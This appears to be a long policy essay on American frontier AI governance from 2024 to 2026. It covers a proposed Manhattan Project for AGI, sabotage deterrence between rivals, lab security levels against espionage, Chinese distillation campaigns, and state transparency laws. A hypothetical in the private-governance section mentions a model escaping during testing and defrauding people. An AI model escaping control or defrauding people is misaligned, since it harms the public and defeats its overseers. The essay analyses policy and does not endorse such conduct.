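On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which conflates AGI with superintelligence.

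The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, but a company that must build a data center wants a customer who can commit for longer. The commission also asked for a "DX" priority rating for items the project needed. It named no sum and, as Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, gave no specific investment strategy.

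Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former aide to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea. He envisioned the government contracting with companies, as he said it had done to build the atomic bomb and reach the Moon. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government have it than the Chinese government. The recommendation included nothing like Hammond's tiers.

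Kuiken told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time and not to count on intelligence agencies for a warning, though he did not claim to know that China was close. Like an argument for a precautionary rule, his reasoning holds that the harm would be so great that the government should act before it has proof. Someone who rejects that reasoning when it supports limits on AI companies needs a further reason to accept it when it supports contracts for them. One possible reason is that a needless contract wastes money, while a needless ban also stops useful work.

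### What a DX rating does

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. As Schadlow explained in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Title I lets the president allocate scarce materials and require businesses to accept and prioritize government contracts for national defense. Title III allows loans, loan guarantees and purchases that help industry expand. A separate power to requisition private property lapsed in 1953.

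Officials use Title I by attaching a rating to an order. *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules sets two ratings: DO orders take preference over unrated orders, and DX orders take preference over both. Most Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating, according to NDIA, a defense industry association, but the Secretary of Defense grants DX to very few programs.

Suppose a factory can make 100 electrical transformers this year. Utilities have ordered 70, and the Air Force has a DO order for 30. An AGI project then places a DX order for 80, also for delivery this year. The project gets its 80, the Air Force gets 20 and waits for the other ten, and the utilities have to wait for all of theirs. Under the rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024) guidance, the factory must accept or reject a DX order in writing within ten working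 days and give reasons for a rejection. If it accepts, it passes the priority rating down its supply chain.

A DX rating gives an order priority but provides no money. It also has no legal force outside the US, so it binds a foreign-owned factory in Arizona but not one in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The rating would therefore have helped a project more with transformers, turbines and construction than with chips, unless the chips were already in the country.

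The Act may allow much more. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that the president could in theory direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalization without a change of ownership, though lawyers dispute whether the president could do it without Congress or the courts.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that the legal answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the law's ambiguities help both sides. An order for the product Anthropic already sells is closer to the Act's ordinary use than an order to build a different one.

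### The reception on the right

Some China hawks adopted the idea at once. Jacob Helberg, a Republican commissioner who advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI and that the countries that first exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. He became an under secretary of state in 2025. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair and a Pentagon official in Trump's first term, told Axios that the new administration was not "completely allergic" to regulating AI, but that he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

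Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global AI race the next Manhattan Project in April 2025, as his department offered federal land for data centers. He was describing a contest that private companies would win with government help. Neither he nor the White House proposed a single program to build AGI.

Free-market critics had already objected to using the Defense Production Act to regulate AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Act to make companies report safety tests of their largest models. The Mercatus Center called parts of that order a significant overreach that set a bad precedent for regulating AI under a procurement law. The objection applies less directly to a DX rating, because Congress wrote Title I of the Act to give defense orders priority.

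A broader complaint from the libertarian Cato Institute does apply. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) described how presidents of both parties have used an expanding definition of national defense to turn a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. If AGI counts as defense, so do the chips, power plants and transformers it needs, and it is hard to say what else would qualify.

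Populists objected to the goal itself. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a public statement in October 2025 that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Someone with that view would see no benefit in a project that developed superintelligence sooner.

Other critics accepted a large national program but preferred Apollo to the Manhattan Project as its model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Matt Chessen of the RAND Corporation and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, argued that AGI would be a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon (Chessen and Martell, 2025). They expected the country that applied it most widely to win, and thought a secret military program would slow adoption and reduce public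 trust. They also warned that a race to build power plants and data centers favors China, which was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. These arguments assume a gradual transition. If Aschenbrenner is right that AI will compress a decade of research into a year, a country may not have time to win by spreading the technology through its economy.

### The objection from sabotage

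In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that advocates of a Manhattan Project for AGI assume China would not try to stop it. A rival that sees the US approaching superintelligence can expect either that the Americans will control it and be able to dominate everyone else, or that they will lose control of it and everyone will suffer. The rival therefore has good reason to stop the project, and could do so by recruiting insiders, corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bombing the data centers, which are too large to hide.

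The three called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They thought the US should accept it and make it more stable, for example by building data centers away from cities and making clear which steps would lead to escalation. They also favored some state intervention, including tighter control of AI chips, better protection for model weights and more chip manufacturing at home.

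The threat of sabotage, however, may not deter a state from building superintelligence. Each side must be able to tell how close the other is, but a data center that serves chatbots looks much like one that trains a superintelligence, and satellites cannot detect a better algorithm. An attack might also delay the work by only a few months, since engineers can keep copies of a model elsewhere and resume training. Bombing a site in Texas would also mean war with a nuclear power, and Chinese leaders would be unlikely to risk that on a guess about American progress.

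Who owns the model also matters little to Beijing. If China finds an American superintelligence intolerable, it will find one built by a private lab just as intolerable, and a private lab is easier to sabotage. The objection therefore counts more against racing in general than against government involvement. A declared national project would also signal intent, however, and the commission's wording, "racing to and acquiring", would have made that intent clear.

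The idea has since appeared in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for slowing down. The plan describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and deliberately enters "mutually assured compute destruction". Open research would make it easier to tell how close a rival is, but it would give up the secrecy that Aschenbrenner considered essential.

### The Genesis Mission and the idea in late 2026

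Congress has not created the commission's program. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to it in name. In his order of November 24, 2025, Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission brings together 15 federal agencies, according to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a White House site.

On July 22, 2026, the department chose the first 278 projects, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing, from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article in the Chinese business and technology outlet Huxiu. The White House put federal commitments at more than $5 billion, and partners promised over $800 million more.

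| | Aim | Money | Secrecy | Control of labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 2023 | Learn whether powerful AI is controllable | Several billion dollars | Sealed sites for the riskiest work | Compulsory cooperation |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Superintelligence before China | Trillions of dollars | Core team at a secure site | Labs merge into a joint venture |
| The commission, 2024 | AGI before China | No figure | Not specified | Contracts and priority ratings |
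| Genesis Mission, 2025–26 | Faster scientific discovery | Over $5 billion, plus partners' money | Open competition for grants | None; companies join as partners |

At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4 percent of the country's output, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today. Aschenbrenner made this comparison, and The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats it. Even if the Genesis Mission spent its $5 billion in a single year, that would be a twentieth as much. The $5 billion would have been enough for Hammond's project, but unlike his project, the mission does not make the labs disclose their plans or train risky models in government facilities.

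The language of a race has lasted longer than the proposals. The White House states on its site that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. But when the administration adopted that term in September 2026, it also announced an accord with the industry, and Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

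Trump also said that month that the Defense Production Act and other existing laws already gave him power over AI threats. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that the Act was due to expire in December and that nobody had tested such laws against frontier models.

RAND has proposed that the US spend money to keep its options open instead of committing to a single path, as Clark (2026) summarized in *Import AI 473*. The proposal includes tools for monitoring computing power, technology for verifying possible agreements, and emergency plans that officials could activate in a crisis. With these preparations, the government could later start a centralized project or negotiate a halt.

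Aschenbrenner's forecast has come partly true. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems, to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. By May 2026, models that find software flaws very quickly had led the White House to prepare to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new systems, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Officials responded by reviewing models that private labs had built. The labs remain separate companies, though Aschenbrenner expected them to merge by 2028.

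## Protecting frontier labs from Chinese espionage, 2024 to 2026

Keeping foreign spies out of frontier labs is probably the easiest of these interventions for a laissez-faire conservative to accept, because governments have long hunted spies and punished thieves. Disagreement begins over proposals to have officials also tell private labs how to guard themselves.

### What a spy could take

A spy could take a lab's model weights, its training methods or the knowledge of its staff. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes. RAND (2024) cited reports that Google spent nearly $200 million to train its Gemini Ultra model, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief with the weights can use the model without training it and ignore the developer's rules about use.

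*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that better training methods halved the compute required for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab with the newest methods needs an eighth as much compute as one whose methods are two years old. A spy who stole the newest methods for a Chinese lab that was two years behind would therefore help it as much as an eightfold increase in its chips.

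Staff carry many of these methods in their heads. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he had heard from friends that the Chinese company ByteDance emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them. Hiring a rival's researcher is usually legal, and it is hard to prove afterward which secrets she took.

When a lab's secrets are stolen, part of the loss falls on the country, and the lab has too little commercial reason to prevent that part. Aschenbrenner pointed out that competition among the labs makes this problem worse. If strict security slowed research by 10 percent, a lab that adopted it alone would fall behind its American rivals, so it would have good reason not to. If every lab adopted it, none would fall behind another, and the country would keep secrets it would otherwise lose.

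This argument could justify a mandate as well as a subsidy. A subsidy can pay for guards and hardware, but it cannot easily make up for time lost in a race, whereas a mandate slows every lab at once. A conservative who uses the argument to defend public help therefore has to explain why it does not also justify a mandate.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave labs and officials a common scale. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier labs, and defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop:

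- SL1 can probably stop amateurs and hackers who attack at random. It relies on ordinary measures such as multifactor authentication and access logs.
- SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. The lab keeps its weights on servers, never on laptops, and brings in outsiders to review its defenses. This level does not cover disloyal employees.
- SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled staff. Few people can reach the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult.
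- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 of them a year. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Except when customers are using the model, the weights stay on a completely isolated network. The lab needs eight independent layers of defense, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

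RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that a lab would probably need help from national security agencies to implement it fully. Some of the measures might take about five years to develop. One difficulty is that labs sell access to their models over the internet, and RAND did not think standard methods could defend a connected system against a determined and capable state.

The experts agreed closely on the two lowest levels but much less on the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND offered the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a legal standard.

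The scale does less to protect training methods than models, as the speed limit in SL4 illustrates. If a model fills two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days of uninterrupted copying, which gives the security team time to notice. A page describing a new training method would get out in a fraction of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore added five parallel levels for training methods. They identified 44 ways to steal them and found that careless talk and other human weaknesses help even unskilled attackers.

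The main proposed remedy is compartmentalization, in which each employee learns only the part of the work they need. At the two highest levels, a lab would also need government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures might require government help.

### How well the labs guard themselves

Labs do not publish where they stand on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. If that is right, most labs can resist ordinary hackers but not a foreign intelligence service. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the top level into a standard companies could adopt, while the labs' security teams try to improve protection without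 slowing development.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Google DeepMind, which perhaps had the best security of any lab, admitted to being at the bottom of its own five-step security scale. He worried more about the theft of training methods than of model weights. He thought GPT-4's weights would not help China much, but that researchers were already inventing the methods for building AGI.

Aschenbrenner believed companies could stop routine industrial espionage on their own, as Wall Street trading firms do even though an employee could give away their most valuable secrets in an hour's conversation. He doubted that companies could stop an all-out Chinese effort. A security expert told him that even after a private crash program, China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if it made that its first priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring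 the chance below 10 percent. This is one unnamed person's judgment, and Aschenbrenner gave no calculation to support it.

He also quoted Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was already downloading the American labs' research and code every night. Andreessen is a leading techno-optimist, so the alarm extended beyond people who wanted the state to take charge.

The best-documented theft case in this chapter is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. Prosecutors alleged that he pasted source code into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. Google did not catch him immediately.

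### Gladstone AI's report

The most sweeping claim appeared in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, had spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and executives, constitutional lawyers and data center builders.

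Several of their sources described serious weaknesses. A former OpenAI researcher told them of one flaw that could give users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said both went unaddressed for months. A researcher said people in his lab joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because spies probably took everything it did.

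The authors based their claim of actual penetration mainly on the same assessment from a former defense official with counterintelligence experience and on their own inference. They reasoned, for example, that if they had heard about OpenAI's flaws, China probably had too. They also cited public cases, including Ding's and an attempt by Chinese hackers to trick OpenAI employees with fraudulent emails. Outsiders cannot check much of it because nearly all the interviewees are anonymous and parts of the text are redacted.

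This evidence makes it quite likely that a capable spy could get into a lab. It does not establish that China has penetrated all of them, since it includes no identified agent or intrusion at most of the companies. But the lack of public proof is not very reassuring, because competent spies leave little trace and labs have reasons to keep quiet about the incidents they find.

Some of their practical findings do not depend on the claim about penetration. An expert who works with the labs told them that reaching SL4 would take at least a year and a half and a massive investment. SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

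After touring a data center with former special forces operators, they also reported that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months, though the cheapest version was easy to block. They said such sabotage could make theft easier, because a lab that loses its most secure site may have to move its work to a less secure one.

### Help that labs may refuse and duties they may not

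Some proposals for giving the labs more protection would offer help that a lab could turn down, while others would impose binding requirements.

| Request | What it would involve | Could a lab refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Agencies warn labs about foreign spies and declassify information faster | Yes |
| Security testing | Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) try to break in and report the flaws | Yes, if the test is only an offer |
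| Staff vetting | Government helps check employees' backgrounds | Yes, unless the law makes clearance a condition of the job |
| Counterintelligence | Agencies pursue spies and disrupt foreign operations | The agencies need little consent |
| Secure sites | Researchers move to guarded or remote buildings | Yes, unless they work on a compulsory national project |
| Security standards | Law sets minimum protections for labs or data centers | No |

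Harris and Harris asked for all of these in some form, and thought much of the list was worth doing even if the government never started an AGI project. They wanted private firms to do background checks, because the official process for a Top Secret clearance was too slow and missed useful information, and an executive order to let labs hire and dismiss people based on the results. They also thought Congress or the president would have to impose more consistent security requirements on data centers.

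Aschenbrenner wanted to impose duties on researchers as well as companies. Employees would face intense vetting, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave. He argued that only government can threaten people with imprisonment for leaking secrets.

Ball was less willing to support intervention. In February 2026, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that frontier labs and data centers faced no cybersecurity rules and that the country relied mainly on faith in the labs. He still opposed imposing such rules at that time because he doubted that officials could design them well and thought the rules would probably make security worse. He also expected advanced AI to change both what a standard could achieve and what people would want from it. He preferred to have private bodies check whether labs kept their own promises.

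His doubts are more convincing about the higher levels than the lower ones. RAND's experts disagreed deeply about what SL4 and SL5 require, so a legislator would have to choose among their views. But the SL3 benchmark includes an existing federal standard for protecting sensitive information on contractors' computers, so officials know how to write rules of that kind, even if they do not know how to protect an AGI.

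Private checks also only partly solve the problem of competition. A verifier can report that a lab has broken its promises, but a lab that promises little can pass the check.

### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

The government has so far mostly offered the labs help with security. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, imposed no security duties on them. It told the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and disloyal insiders. Its proposed technical standards for high-security data centers were for military and intelligence use, and its proposed center for sharing warnings about AI security would serve critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

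On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, but one paragraph gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint attack exercises, help vet staff, strengthen data centers and pay for security research that companies cannot undertake alone. The paragraph covers much of what Harris and Harris wanted, but without the compulsion. It provided no new money, because the memorandum depends on what Congress appropriates.

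In the same memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company may be able to disable or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so a lab that loses its contracts could still receive warnings about spies, but only with a waiver.

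The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the memorandum and Executive Order 14409 as part of a largely voluntary approach to AI. It also notes an apparent shift in attention since the Biden years, from aligning models with human values to protecting them from outside threats.

### Copying models through their outputs

A Chinese company can learn a good deal from an American model through distillation, without breaking into a lab's systems. The developer sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The method is common and often legitimate, since labs use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but American labs forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

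The question became urgent in July 2026 with the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that anyone can download. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

On September 8, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

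According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and bought access through a gray market of intermediaries that hid where requests came from. When a lab blocked one route, software switched to another. Some campaigns collected the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers, which gives the model being trained more to learn from.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times). Distillation is common, but that does not rebut the charge that the companies evaded blocks and broke the terms of service.

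The agencies' strongest claim was that copying is the core of these companies' strategy. Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese labs for campaigns against Claude. But neither disclosure measured how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted. Chinese labs also make their own discoveries. Harris and Harris, who have little inclination to praise these labs, wrote that three techniques DeepSeek implemented and published raised its compute efficiency more than tenfold.

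Isolated networks and armed guards would not prevent distillation, because the copier uses the same service that paying customers use. The labs have to recognize suspicious accounts and limit what a model reveals. Government can still help by pooling information, because the Chinese companies spread their requests over several American providers and each provider sees only part of a campaign.

By mid-October, the administration had not adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation or responded to it by adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would restrict American exports to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described Anthropic's own response, which included stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning.

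### What strict security would cost

The case for strict security depends on how much it slows research. American labs that halve the compute they need three times in two years gain an eightfold advantage over a rival that stands still. If security slows them by 10 percent and nothing leaks, they make 2.7 halvings and keep a 6.5-fold advantage, which is far better than losing the whole advantage. But if it slows them by half, the advantage is only 2.8-fold, the same as if they had worked at full speed and let half of their progress leak. Nobody has measured the slowdown or the leakage. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that defenses against state hackers would slow research a lot, including safety research.

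Much of the slowdown could come from losing staff. One senior lab researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of his colleagues were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cited an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. The Harrises argued that Beijing pressures researchers through relatives in China and also targets American citizens of Chinese origin. They acknowledged that such researchers have been invaluable and suggested expanding a program that lets national laboratories employ vetted foreigners.

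Screening that treats ancestry as a warning sign would be unjust to loyal researchers and could drive them to work for competitors abroad. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, partly because it had created a perception of bias against people of Chinese descent.

Labs would lose still more staff by moving to remote sites. Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to work at a startup instead. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, replied that SL5 would affect only the small groups who work directly with the weights. But the later RAND study found that protecting training methods requires broader restrictions, because these are spread across people, documents and conversations.

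Secrecy also conflicts with the open-source AI that Ball entered the field to defend. A legal duty to keep a model's weights secret would amount to a ban on open release. Aschenbrenner defended secrecy with a story from 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded his fellow physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb. Secrecy helped because the Germans did not find the answer themselves. It would help less against Chinese labs that find and publish new methods, and Americans can use those publications too.

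Finally, protecting the labs could give the state more control over them. Officials who vet a lab's employees can influence who builds its models, and labs that work closely with the agencies may have to tell them a lot about their designs. Secrets held by the government can also be stolen. Hackers once took 22 million security clearance files from it, as Aschenbrenner himself noted, and the Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract more attacks.

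The word "willing" in Trump's memorandum gives labs some protection against coercion. But it is harder for them to refuse a government that is a major customer and that forced Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models in the same month.

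## Private governance and transparency rules, 2024 to 2026

Ball prefers private checks on the labs to security rules written by officials, a position he developed partly as an alternative to California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill in February 2024, and it became the best-known American attempt to regulate frontier models directly.

### California's SB 1047

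In its final form, the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A developer would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. This was a precautionary rule, because a company could break it before its model had hurt anyone.

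Ball objected mainly to the bill's reliance on negligence lawsuits. Under negligence law, a company owes damages if it took less care than a reasonable company would have and someone suffered foreseeable harm as a result. Ball (2025) argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that this test fails for a machine that can help with almost any intellectual task, because almost any misuse of it is foreseeable. He imagined an ape selling spring water that gives other apes human intelligence. If the seller had to pay for everything the drinkers later did with that intelligence, nobody would stay in the business. American law does not let victims of telephone fraud sue the phone company, and he thought AI developers should have similar protection.

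He also had practical objections. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first standards for AI, in whichever cases happened to reach them. Because a developer that keeps its weights private can always take more precautions than one that publishes them, he expected any negligence rule to hold open-source developers liable however careful they were. He also thought a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by much more than a month, in a race with China where "every month matters". This last argument is stronger if one expects AGI sooner.

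Other critics attacked the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, pointed out that no research had found models above 10^26 operations to be especially dangerous. The number was a rough way of catching the next generation of models. Its weakness became clearer in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which gets better answers by spending more time on each question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

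Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. His objection resembles the critics' complaint about the threshold, but it is hardly an argument for less regulation.

### Transparency laws in California and New York

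Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. This transparency rule makes developers publish their safety policies and report incidents but lets them choose their own safeguards. By then, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which originally banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to drop the ban, cut the fines and adopt much of California's wording.

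| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | All who train such models | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Main duty | Follow a safety plan and take reasonable care | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
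| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's compute cost, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

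SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Both laws cover models a company uses only internally. This matters to people who expect AGI because the first models that can automate AI research will probably be used inside a lab before any customer sees them.

Ball said in August 2025 that the drafters of SB 53 had respected technical reality and shown some restraint. He gave a fuller reason in his February 2026 Hyperdimensional essay opposing security standards for labs. Critics complained that neither law requires any particular safeguard, but Ball considered this at least partly a strength because nobody knows which safeguards are best. The laws also required little change from the leading companies. OpenAI had already published its safety policy voluntarily for over two years, so the main change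 was that it now had a legal duty to follow it.

Accelerationists were less accommodating. David Sacks accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of spreading fear to capture its regulators. When Assemblyman Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, ran for Congress, the political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz made him its first target.

### Ball's plan for private governance

Ball did not want to leave everything to the labs, but he doubted officials' foresight. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, he therefore argued for private rule-making. He reasoned that because governments can imprison people, the law rightly makes it hard for them to change rules quickly, whereas a private body has no such power and can experiment. He compared writing AI regulations now to designing an environmental permit system for a Mars colony while still on the way to found it. One reader replied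 that environmental rules would become urgent if somebody planned to poison the colony's water, and that some proposed AI rules exist to prevent deaths.

Ball's 2025 paper also gave reasons to distrust a single federal AI agency. Schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies stand to lose from AI, and each could lobby that agency to slow it down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check a model's work. Congress might also underfund the agency. Ball noted that the bureau that enforces chip export controls had too little funding and outdated computers despite bipartisan support. He asked why people who distrust other monopolies assume that regulation must be a monopoly.

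His alternative drew on a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies to set safety standards. Applicants must show technical skill and independence from the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies and seek certification, or stay out and accept the law as it is.
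3. The private body publishes its standards and audits each developer once a year.
4. A certified developer gains a safe harbor, meaning that people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model cannot sue the developer.
5. The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
6. The commission regularly reviews the private bodies and can revoke the license of one that has been negligent. Every developer certified by that body then loses its protection.

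The safe harbor would cover only lawsuits over injury and damage caused by misuse. A lab could still be sued if its model escaped during testing and defrauded people, and civil rights and consumer protection laws would apply as before.

Suppose a criminal gang uses a lab's model to shut down a chain of hospitals, which lose $200 million, and the police never find the gang. Today the hospitals could sue the lab for negligence, arguing that it should have foreseen and blocked the misuse, and a jury might have to decide how careful a lab should be. If the lab were certified under Ball's plan, a judge would dismiss that claim. The hospitals would have to prove something worse than negligence, such as that managers knew the model's filters had failed and hid the failure.

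If the certifier had discovered at its last audit that the lab no longer monitored for such attacks, and had not acted, the commission could revoke the certifier's license. The lab would then lose its protection, and so would a rival lab that used the same certifier and had done nothing wrong. Ball intended this result. A careful lab that shares a certifier with a careless one has good reason to leave before something goes wrong, so a certifier known to be lenient should lose its best customers. He left open whether the lab would also lose protection for an attack that had already happened. If it did not, the hospitals would still get nothing.

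### Regulating companies rather than models

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed in their July 2025 paper that a frontier AI law should cover companies based on how much they spend. For example, it could cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House.

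They argued that a company's size changes more slowly than its technology and is easier to measure. Legislators who count training compute have to decide, for example, whether to include compute used to produce artificial training data or compute used in a failed run that engineers restarted. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute that runs it might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and labs could design their models to stay just below the limit.

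Some of the worst dangers also do not depend on the properties of any one model. A lab might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A company could also combine a capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker one that has it. The two authors compared frontier labs to banks. Regulators supervise banks continuously because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

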